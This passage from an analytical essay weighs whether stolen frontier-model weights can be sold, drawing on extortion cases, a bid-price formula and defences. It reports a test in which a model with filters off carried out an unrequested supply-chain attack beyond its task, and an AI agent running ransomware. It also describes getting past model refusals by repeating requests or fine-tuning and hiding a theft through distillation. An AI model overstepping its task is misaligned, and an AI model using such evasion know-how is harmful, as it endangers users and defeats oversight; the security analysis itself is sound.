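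The lag in general ability may also be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, which would put the real lag closer to eight months. But the analysis calls its data imperfect and notes that some testers may have used degraded versions of the open-weight models. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, objects that Epoch AI's index and CAISI's tests both rely on simple standard set-ups, and that models may perform differently with the coding tools their developers trained them to use.

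An exploit can stop working overnight without warning, whereas stolen weights keep working but lose their advantage as free models improve. Even the cautious estimate of an exploit's lifespan, one year, is longer than any of these lags before free models catch up. A thief therefore has less time to find a buyer for weights, which makes them harder to sell in this respect.

The lag before open-weight models catch up starts when the closed model is released, so an unreleased model may be worth more. If a thief copies a model three months before its release, and open-weight developers match it four months after its release, the buyer can have a lead of up to seven months. During the first three months, nobody outside the company can legally use the model. If the thief copies it three months after its release instead, the buyer's lead is at most one month.

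### Exclusivity and repairs

Every additional person who uses an exploit makes it more likely that a victim will notice and the software's maker will fix the flaw. Stolen weights work just as well when other people have copies. A buyer who wants help writing malicious software therefore loses little if ten other people have the model too, and he has less reason than an exploit buyer to worry that the thief kept a copy.

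A company or government that wants to get ahead of its rivals would still care who else has the weights, because a rival might buy a copy too. A thief could sell to several customers, but any of them could resell the file for less. So weights are easier to sell than exploits to a buyer who only wants to use them, but about as hard to sell to one who wants an advantage over others.

An anonymous seller of weights also has less to do after the sale. Peter Williams's buyer paid for updates to the exploits, but weights don't need repairs of that kind. The seller can cut off contact once the buyer has checked the file and got the model running.

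### Recognising a stolen model

If a buyer runs a stolen model privately on his own machines, its owner has almost no chance of recognising it. This makes weights easier than exploits to sell to spies and others who want secrecy.

The owner has a better chance if the buyer sells access to the model or passes on copies. With a copy of the file, it can compare the weights directly. *EverTracer* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including one based on the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights, a and b:

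similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If an original model had only two weights, 0.2 and 0.6, and a thief retrained it slightly so that they became 0.21 and 0.58, the similarity between the two lists would be 0.9997. Identical lists would score 1. A high score could easily be a coincidence with only two weights, but two separately trained models with billions of weights would normally score close to zero.

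If the owner can only ask the model questions, identification is less reliable. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that a model's answers vary more than its weights do. Some methods search for strange prompts that one particular model answers in a distinctive way. According to *EverTracer*, small changes to the input can make these methods fail, and the prompts look unnatural, so a suspicious operator might block them.

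A developer can prepare for a theft by making its model recognizable. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post on the motives for such thefts, Dave Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret passphrase. The developer could then enter the passphrase into a suspicious service and check the response. A buyer might remove the response by retraining the model, but could not test whether this had worked without knowing the passphrase. Weights are therefore harder to sell to anyone who plans to offer the model openly, because the developer might recognize it.

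### What a buyer could afford to bid

A simple formula combines most of these properties:

highest bid = q × (v × (L − d) − C) − R

Here q is the chance that the goods are genuine, and v is the monthly value to the buyer of the model's lead over free models. L is the length of that lead in months, counted from the theft, and d is the delay before the buyer can use the model. C is the cost of running the model, and R is the expected loss from exposure, for example through prosecution or sanctions. R applies even if the goods are fake, because the seller may be an undercover investigator.

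Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.5, v is $5 million, L is four months, d is one month, C is $2 million and R is $1 million. The buyer gets three useful months, worth $15 million. Subtracting the running cost leaves $13 million, and multiplying by q gives $6.5 million. After subtracting R, the highest bid is $5.5 million.

| Case | Highest bid |
|---|---|
| The numbers above | $5.5 million |
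| The delay is three months | $0.5 million |
| A good demonstration raises q to 0.9 | $10.7 million |
| The model is unreleased, so the lead is seven months | $13 million |
| The buyer has no chips, so running the model costs $10 million | $1.5 million |
| The expected cost of exposure is $8 million | No bid |

Each month of delay lowers the bid by $2.5 million, so it reaches zero after about 3.2 months. Miller's broker said exploits often took a month or two to sell. If weights took as long, they could lose most of their value during the negotiations.

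The formula uses a constant monthly value for the lead until it disappears, but the lead shrinks as free models improve. If v fell steadily from $5 million to zero over the four months, the three useful months would be worth about $5.6 million instead of $15 million, and the highest bid would drop to $0.8 million.

The formula also leaves out lasting value, such as what engineers learn from studying the model. A buyer who wants to watch his own population or develop weapons may keep using the model after free ones have caught up. On the other hand, the formula has no term for other people who hold the same file or for legal access to the model. A buyer who can open an account should count only what the stolen copy adds, which could be very little.

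This sets a maximum price. A thief with only one interested buyer and a file that loses value every week would probably have to accept much less than that.

### Who might buy

A government with the stolen weights could run the model without the developer watching, and could retrain it to remove its safeguards. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance and weapons development as possible uses. He thinks some countries might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but assumes that only those competing to build the most advanced AI would be interested.

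Those countries also have the best alternatives, because their spies may be able to steal the weights themselves. RAND concluded in 2024 that developers could not yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. A state with weaker hackers has more reason to buy from a thief, but it is also less likely to have spare chips. Such a state could use an open-weight model or buy access to a closed one through a front company. The best customer would be a government that has plenty of computing power but can't get into the developer's network itself, and there are probably few of those.

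A rival AI company would have the chips and engineers to run a stolen model within days. But it would also have a lot to lose from a lawsuit, and if it gave customers access to the model, the owner might recognise it.

A rival might be more interested in how the owner built the model than in the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats this knowledge as a separate asset from the weights. It cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Weights reveal some of these methods, but much of the knowledge is in code, documents and the heads of employees, whom a rival can hire.

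A rival can also train its own model on the answers of the model it wants to copy, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. This method, called distillation, requires only accounts with the developer, which cost much less than stolen weights and carry less legal risk. The resulting model is usually worse than the original, and the developer may notice the rival's queries and close the accounts.

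Stolen weights would remove both of those limits. The buyer could query the model as often as its chips allowed, with nobody watching, and could train its own model on the probabilities the stolen one gives to every possible next token instead of just the finished text. It could then delete the stolen file and sell only its own model, which would have different weights, so comparing the two files would not reveal the theft. The ability to do this is probably the strongest reason for a dishonest company to buy stolen weights.

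A criminal gang might want a model that never refuses to help it break into computers or write convincing scams. It can already download something close. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but complied after the request was repeated a few times. A gang can also buy stolen accounts at a steep discount.

Criminals would therefore bid little for most stolen models. They might pay more for a model that was far better at hacking than any free one, since a gang that earns millions from ransomware could afford both the weights and the chips. But the gang would still need people to run the model, and until an open-weight model caught up, a stolen account with access to the same model might work just as well.

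A reseller could buy the weights once and sell copies or access to many customers, but his first customers could then undercut him. Brokers such as Operation Zero already have customers who accept stolen goods, though none of these brokers is known to deal in weights.

Selling access avoids that problem because the file stays on the reseller's servers. But the reseller must compete with the developer, which has more chips and uses them more efficiently, and with sellers of stolen accounts, who pay nothing for computing. He could still charge high prices to people the developer refuses to serve, as long as the developer didn't discover the service.

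### Banerjee's doubts about resale value

Banerjee doubts that stolen weights have much financial value, although he thinks a state might pay $100 million for them. His post, which he describes as hastily written, contains arguments rather than data.

His first reason is that frontier weights add little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The lag is longer than that, averaging four months for general ability, with estimates of up to seven for hacking. A model can also be much further ahead in one area than the average suggests. Still, the argument is sound for most models that have been on sale for a few months, because a buyer of the stolen weights would be paying for what remains of a short lead.

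His second argument is that a thief could not make money by selling public access. Even Russia, he argues, could not match OpenAI's prices, because it has fewer chips and lacks OpenAI's economies of scale. He allows an exception for a stolen, unreleased model that offered the best performance for its price, but expects the developer to respond by releasing its own best model. The argument is convincing for a public service, but it has little force for a buyer who would use the model himself, since he would not need to undercut anyone.

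Banerjee's third reason is that weights reveal the model's architecture but not much else about how to build the next one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly agree because they think access to weights exposes only some of the methods. Banerjee suggests that a model trained on a company's internal documents might reveal trade secrets if someone asked it the right questions. A reader replied that the training data probably didn't include such documents, but that the weights might reveal something about what it did include.

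He also points out that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too. In that case the thief could sell them together, and the package would be worth more than the weights alone.

The argument about research also leaves out what the model itself can do, as Banerjee recognises when he discusses unreleased models. He imagines a future OpenAI model that makes AI research five times faster and that only OpenAI can use. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same amount. He sees decent value in stealing such a model, but less if it did not speed up research.

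An ordinary model is unlikely to sell for his figure of $100 million. With the other numbers from the first example unchanged, a buyer would bid that much only if the lead were worth about $68 million a month to them. A government might value a large acceleration of its AI research that highly, but it is hard to see why anyone would pay $100 million for a model that a free one will match in four months.

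## What could happen to stolen weights that nobody buys

A thief who finds no buyer for a leading model's weights can keep or use them, demand money from the developer, pass them to a government, publish them or delete them. The weights are easy to copy, so he can do several of these in turn. No theft of a leading general-purpose model's weights has been publicly confirmed, so the precedents come from exploits, stolen records and leaks of weaker models.

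### Keeping the model, handing it over or deleting it

Keeping the file is the easiest choice. Two terabytes fit on an ordinary hard drive, and the only drawback of waiting is that the model loses value as open-weight models improve. The Shadow Brokers wrote their last post in October 2017 without saying what they would do with any files they had left. They may have kept, sold or deleted them.

A thief who is a skilled hacker and can get chips could make more money by using the model to find flaws in software and selling the exploits. Exploits have established brokers, and a buyer could not tell that a stolen model had found the flaws. The thief would not have to give anyone the weights, and he could avoid the running costs by using someone else's cloud account. There is no public case of a thief using stolen weights this way, but Buckeye and APT31 showed that hackers can use other people's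 tools quietly for years.

A government might get the weights by paying for them or by offering the thief protection from prosecution. Peter Williams sold his exploits to a Russian broker. A government might also take the weights without asking, as Russian hackers allegedly did with NSA files on an employee's home computer. The police can do the same. In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) and its partners took over the systems of LockBit, a ransomware gang, and obtained its source code and data stolen from its victims.

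Deletion is the hardest outcome to document, because a frightened thief who erases the file has no reason to announce it. A thief can also lose his copy. After the police operation, LockBit threatened to publish data from Fulton County, Georgia, unless someone paid by 29 February. It removed the county from its website that day, although the county said nobody had paid. Experts told Krebs on Security (2024) that LockBit was probably bluffing because the police had taken the data. An AI developer that receives a threat should therefore ask for recent proof that the thief still has the weights.

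### Demanding money from the developer

The developer is the only potential buyer that can easily check that the stolen weights are genuine, since it can compare part of the file with its own copy. But it already has the weights, so it would be paying for a promise that nobody else will get them.

No payment can prove that the thief has kept this promise. He can film himself deleting a file or hand over the password to his server, and still have another copy in a drawer. The most a developer should pay is therefore

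(chance of release if it refuses − chance of release if it pays) × loss from a release

Suppose a release would cost the developer $200 million, and paying the thief would lower the chance of a release from 60 to 40 percent. It would then be worth paying up to $40 million. If paying didn't change the chance of a release, it would be worth nothing, however large the potential loss.

Extortionists say their business depends on keeping their word. The LockBit gang argued in its ransom notes that nobody would pay in future if it failed to delete data after a payment. The National Crime Agency's *NCA leads international investigation targeting world's most harmful ransomware group* reports that LockBit's systems still held data from victims who had paid. Reputation also matters less to someone who has stolen a single model, because he may never need another victim to believe him.

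Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims and payments, paid a ransom to a gang that did not control every copy of the stolen data. The gang, BlackCat, supplied ransomware to freelance hackers, called affiliates, who broke into companies in return for 60 to 90 percent of the ransom. On 1 March 2024, a bitcoin address linked to BlackCat received about $22 million. Two days later, an affiliate complained on a crime forum that BlackCat had kept his share, and said he still had the data.

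In April a second gang, RansomHub, demanded money from Change Healthcare and claimed to have four terabytes of its data, according to KFF Health News' *Data Stolen From Change Healthcare Ransomed In Second Attack*. BenefitsPRO (2024) reported that RansomHub said it was associated with the unpaid affiliate. Patient data leaked despite the payment. Andrew Witty, chief executive of UnitedHealth, Change Healthcare's parent company, later confirmed the $22 million payment to Congress. When the chair asked whether he could rule out that the hackers had made copies, he answered, "I cannot affirmatively say that. No," according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned*.

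PowerSchool, which sells software to schools, had what looked like better evidence that its stolen data had been deleted. In December 2024 a hacker stole data on more than 60 million pupils and nine million teachers. The company paid, and the hacker sent a video that appeared to show the files being deleted. Dissent (2025) reports in *PowerSchool paid a hacker's extortion demand* that the company then told its clients it believed the data was gone and would not spread further.

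In May 2025 someone used the data to threaten individual school districts. Smalley cites a source who said that four school boards had received demands (*Despite ransom payment, PowerSchool hacker now extorting individual school districts*). PowerSchool found that the samples matched the data stolen in December. The video may have been genuine, but it could only have shown one copy being deleted.

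These cases don't show how often thieves break their promises, because nothing newsworthy happens when a thief really deletes the data. Paying may itself attract attention. Max Smeets, who wrote a book on ransomware, compared press coverage of 100 companies that paid with coverage of 100 that refused. Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect* reports that those that paid were more likely to be written about. The payment may not be the cause, since companies with more embarrassing breaches may also be more willing to pay.

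Most victims of mass data theft now refuse to pay. According to SecurityWeek, citing Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, about 20 percent of organisations paid after hackers exploited the file-transfer program GoAnywhere. Fewer than 2.5 percent paid after a similar attack on MOVEit, and almost none after attacks on Cleo and on Oracle's business software. The gang behind the 2025 Oracle attack earned very little, even though Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) describes the attack as close to ideal for extortion, because the data was often sensitive and victims could not work out what the thieves had taken.

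However, a few victims pay a great deal. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) puts the average payment in the second quarter of 2026 at about $1.9 million and the median at $150,000. Some very large payments to suppress stolen data, many linked to attacks on law firms, raised the average. Yet the share of victims who paid was the lowest on record, according to Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026).

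A leading model's weights are more like a law firm's secrets than a school's list of pupils, because one rich owner would bear much of the loss if they were published. A thief who finds no other buyer might therefore demand money from the developer to keep them private. The developer has a reason to refuse that a law firm lacks, because the weights will lose value as open-weight models catch up. If it expects them to catch up in six months, it should not pay for a longer silence.

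### Locking models instead of stealing them

An attacker can also make money from a model without taking it, by encrypting the owner's copy and selling the key. Sysdig, a security company, found an attempt at this in July 2026. The attacker, whom Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER and had already been following, uses an AI agent to carry out break-ins.

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes the first attack, in which the agent entered through a server running Langflow, a tool for building applications on language models. It then encrypted 1,342 configuration records on a separate database server and deleted the originals. The program displayed the encryption key once but never saved or sent it, so the owner could not have recovered the records by paying. Sysdig called the attack ransomware driven end to end by a language model, although CyberScoop noted that the agent had not carried out every step.

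The attacker later returned to the same Langflow server with a purpose-built program called ENCFORGE. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) lists about 180 file types that the program looks for, including the usual formats for model weights and training data. ENCFORGE encrypts files with a random key and then encrypts that key with a public key, so only someone with the matching private key can recover the files. In the ransom note, the attacker threatened to delete the private key unless victims made contact within seven days. ENCFORGE had no function for sending files elsewhere, and Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker had stolen the models.

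This kind of attack avoids most of the obstacles to selling weights. The attacker doesn't need an outside buyer or chips to run the model. The owner already knows what the model is worth and can check that the decryption key works by trying it on a single file. Nobody can verify a promise to delete stolen weights.

The cost of rebuilding the model still limits the ransom. Clark estimates that rebuilding a model that a company has fine-tuned for its own use costs $75,000 to $500,000, including several training runs and engineers' time. If rebuilding would cost $500,000 and the owner thought the key had a 70 percent chance of working, it should pay at most $350,000. Downtime would raise that limit, and a recent backup would lower it to the cost of redoing the work since the last copy. Sysdig sells products against such attacks and does not show how it made the estimate.

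A leading developer probably has several copies of its weights, so losing one would hardly matter. The attack mainly threatens smaller companies without backups, and evidence of the threat even to them is limited. Sysdig reports no payment and doesn't say how many models were encrypted. Its first report also mentions planted text and a "jail" on the Langflow server, which suggests that the server may have been a decoy.

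Victims seem somewhat more willing to pay when attackers encrypt their data than when attackers only steal it. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48 percent of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted paid the ransom. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware* reports Coveware figures for the third quarter of 2025, when 19 percent of victims paid if attackers had only stolen data, compared with 23 percent of all victims. Sophos and Coveware studied different groups of victims, so the true gap is probably smaller than the difference between 48 and 19 percent.

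Clark recommends keeping offline copies of important models. These protect against an attacker encrypting the originals, but each extra copy of a valuable closed model is another that could be stolen.

### From published weights to harm

A thief might publish the weights out of anger at the developer, for fame, or to carry out a threat so that his next victim believes him. A government might publish them to damage a rival country's company. The Shadow Brokers and the EA hackers both published after their sales failed, and whoever leaked LLaMA published the weights without trying to sell them.

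Copying would be the quickest of the steps between the file's publication and any harm. On a file-sharing network, people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. Once others have a complete copy, the thief can disconnect and the file will keep spreading.

Next, somebody has to run the model. At an illustrative rent of $3 per chip per hour, the ten chips that a two-terabyte model needs would cost $720 a day. Quantising the model to fit on three chips would reduce the rent to $216 a day. A criminal gang could afford this, but very few people could run the model at home. Hobbyists might first have to adapt their software, as they did within days for LLaMA.

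The user then has to remove the safeguards. Some are separate programs on the developer's servers that check questions and answers for dangerous content, and a stolen copy runs without them. The model was also trained to refuse certain requests, but people can weaken these refusals by fine-tuning it on examples in which it complies. Fine-tuning a very large model takes more computing power than running it, but only one person needs to do it and upload the result.

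Finally, somebody has to use the model against a victim, which is where weights differ most from EternalBlue. WannaCry's attackers paid nothing extra for each new victim because the worm ran on the computers it infected. A stolen model runs on the attacker's chips, so every attack costs money. AISI's long simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus, and at that price 200,000 separate attacks would cost $17 million.

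That comparison is only reassuring if the attacker uses the model for every break-in. He could instead have it find one new flaw and write a worm, which would spread without the model. WannaCry appeared two months after Microsoft issued a patch, but a worm built on a zero-day could spread before any patch existed. The attacker would still need a flaw as useful as the one EternalBlue exploited, and such flaws are rare.

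No patch can stop a published model the way Microsoft's patch stopped EternalBlue. But a release adds danger only to the extent that the stolen model can do things the best open-weight models can't, so the added danger will shrink as open-weight models improve. They may catch up within months. If a free model can already write the same phishing email, publishing another model that can do so changes little.

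JADEPUFFER shows how much an attacker can do without any known theft of weights. Clark does not identify the model behind the agent. None of the agent's techniques were new. It used a Langflow flaw that the US government had listed as actively exploited in May 2025, more than a year before the attack. On the database server, it also tried a login bypass from 2021 and a default signing key that had been public since 2020. An attacker would not need a better model against systems this badly maintained, but might need one against well-defended systems.

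### Models restricted for their hacking ability

Models that developers restrict because they are good at hacking, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, resemble the NSA's tools more closely than other models do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios.

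The owner of an unreleased model that can find exploits has, as the NSA did, a way to break into computers that the public cannot get. Releasing the model would therefore add more to what attackers can do than releasing an ordinary model would. Some of the harm would come through the exploits it finds. Software makers can patch the underlying flaws one at a time, but nobody can recall the model.

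Even if a developer restricts who may use a model's hacking abilities, those abilities may still be in the weights. The version of Astra on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests. If it uses the same weights as the restricted-access version and differs mainly in its filters, a thief who copied the weights of either version would get the full hacking abilities.

The Next Web reported in September 2026 that AISI had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, which is roughly what such a thief would have. In 29.2 percent of the runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (breaking into software that other people trust and install). Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the task. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent.

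This all happened in a simulation, so it does not measure how often such an attack would work against real companies. But it suggests that a criminal running a stolen copy could cause damage he did not intend, much as NotPetya spread from Ukraine to the rest of the world.

Unlike the NSA, an AI developer can benefit from having flaws fixed. The NSA kept EternalBlue secret because it needed the flaw that the tool exploited to stay unpatched. Anthropic and OpenAI lose nothing if software makers use Mythos Preview or Astra to find and fix flaws. By the time a thief published such a model, many of the flaws it could find might already be fixed.

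### What developers and governments could do

The best time to act is before the theft. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a foreign government stealing a powerful model with an insider's help. They note that a theft is easier to detect after it has happened, but that the warning is then much less useful. They suggest that the US government regularly interview AI company employees, place inspectors inside the companies, staff a hotline with specialists and run response drills. Intelligence agencies could also watch for signs that a foreign government is planning a theft.

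Wasil and colleagues think that once the weights were stolen, the government would have few options and might need an agreement with everyone who had a copy. They therefore want most of the effort to go into prevention. Their scenario is a planning exercise, so it is not evidence of how well these measures would work. A lone thief who told nobody would also be harder to notice than a government making preparations.

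A thief who advertises stolen weights also warns their developer. The Shadow Brokers' January 2017 listing probably helped the NSA decide to alert Microsoft, and the public release came three months later. TeamPCP gave Mistral only a week. With either amount of notice, a developer could find out what the thief had, cancel his access and alert the companies most at risk.

The developer could also use its own copy of the model to search widely used software for flaws and report what it finds. This works best if it starts long before any theft, because software makers need time to write patches and their customers need time to install them. The month between Microsoft's patch and the release of EternalBlue was not enough. Running the model again, or with a better method, may also find flaws that the first search missed. Old devices whose makers no longer exist will never get a patch. Patching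 also doesn't protect against the model's other uses, such as fraud or help with biological weapons.

Takedown notices can get the file removed from large websites and discourage law-abiding companies from using it. Fewer people would then try the model, especially among those who need a cloud company's chips. But a criminal can get the file elsewhere and rename it before uploading it to a rented machine. Cloud companies would have to inspect their customers' files to find it, which most customers would resent. Meta's notices did not stop LLaMA from spreading, though they may have slowed it.

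Disclosure can also help the thief, because confirming that the weights on offer are genuine removes the doubt that keeps buyers away and lets the thief ask for more. It would be safer to tell the government and major software makers privately at first, and to go public once a release looked likely. A developer might abuse this advice to hide an embarrassing theft, so someone outside the company should have a say in the timing. The developer should also avoid PowerSchool's mistake of passing on a thief's assurance that the data has been deleted.

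### Whether weak demand lowers the risk

If stolen weights are hard to sell, fewer people should want to steal them. A criminal who wants money can steal payment data or carry out an ordinary ransomware attack instead. TeamPCP earned very little from a huge number of thefts, which may discourage others.

The opposing argument is that weak demand mostly changes what thieves do with models. A thief who cannot sell a model may publish it, and one who expects this problem may encrypt models instead of stealing them. SecurityWeek's report on Coveware's figures similarly suggests that gangs may return to encryption because so few victims now pay over stolen data.

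Both arguments can be right at once. Nobody has the data to estimate the real numbers, but as an invented example, suppose that thieves would steal ten models over some period if weights were easy to sell, and that they would sell nine quietly and publish one. If weights were hard to sell, they might steal only four, publish two and delete the other two. Thefts would fall by 60 percent, but releases would double, and the total harm would rise if a release did more than nine times as much damage as a quiet sale.

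Weak demand can only deter thieves who care about the price. It would not deter a government that wants the model for itself or an employee with a grudge. Even criminals may respond slowly. The ransomware gang CL0P carried out its Oracle attack after nearly all the victims of its MOVEit and Cleo attacks had refused to pay, perhaps because, with so many victims, even a few payments were worth the trouble.

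Deterrence also requires a thief to think about buyers before he steals. TeamPCP seems to have copied Mistral's code before looking for a buyer.
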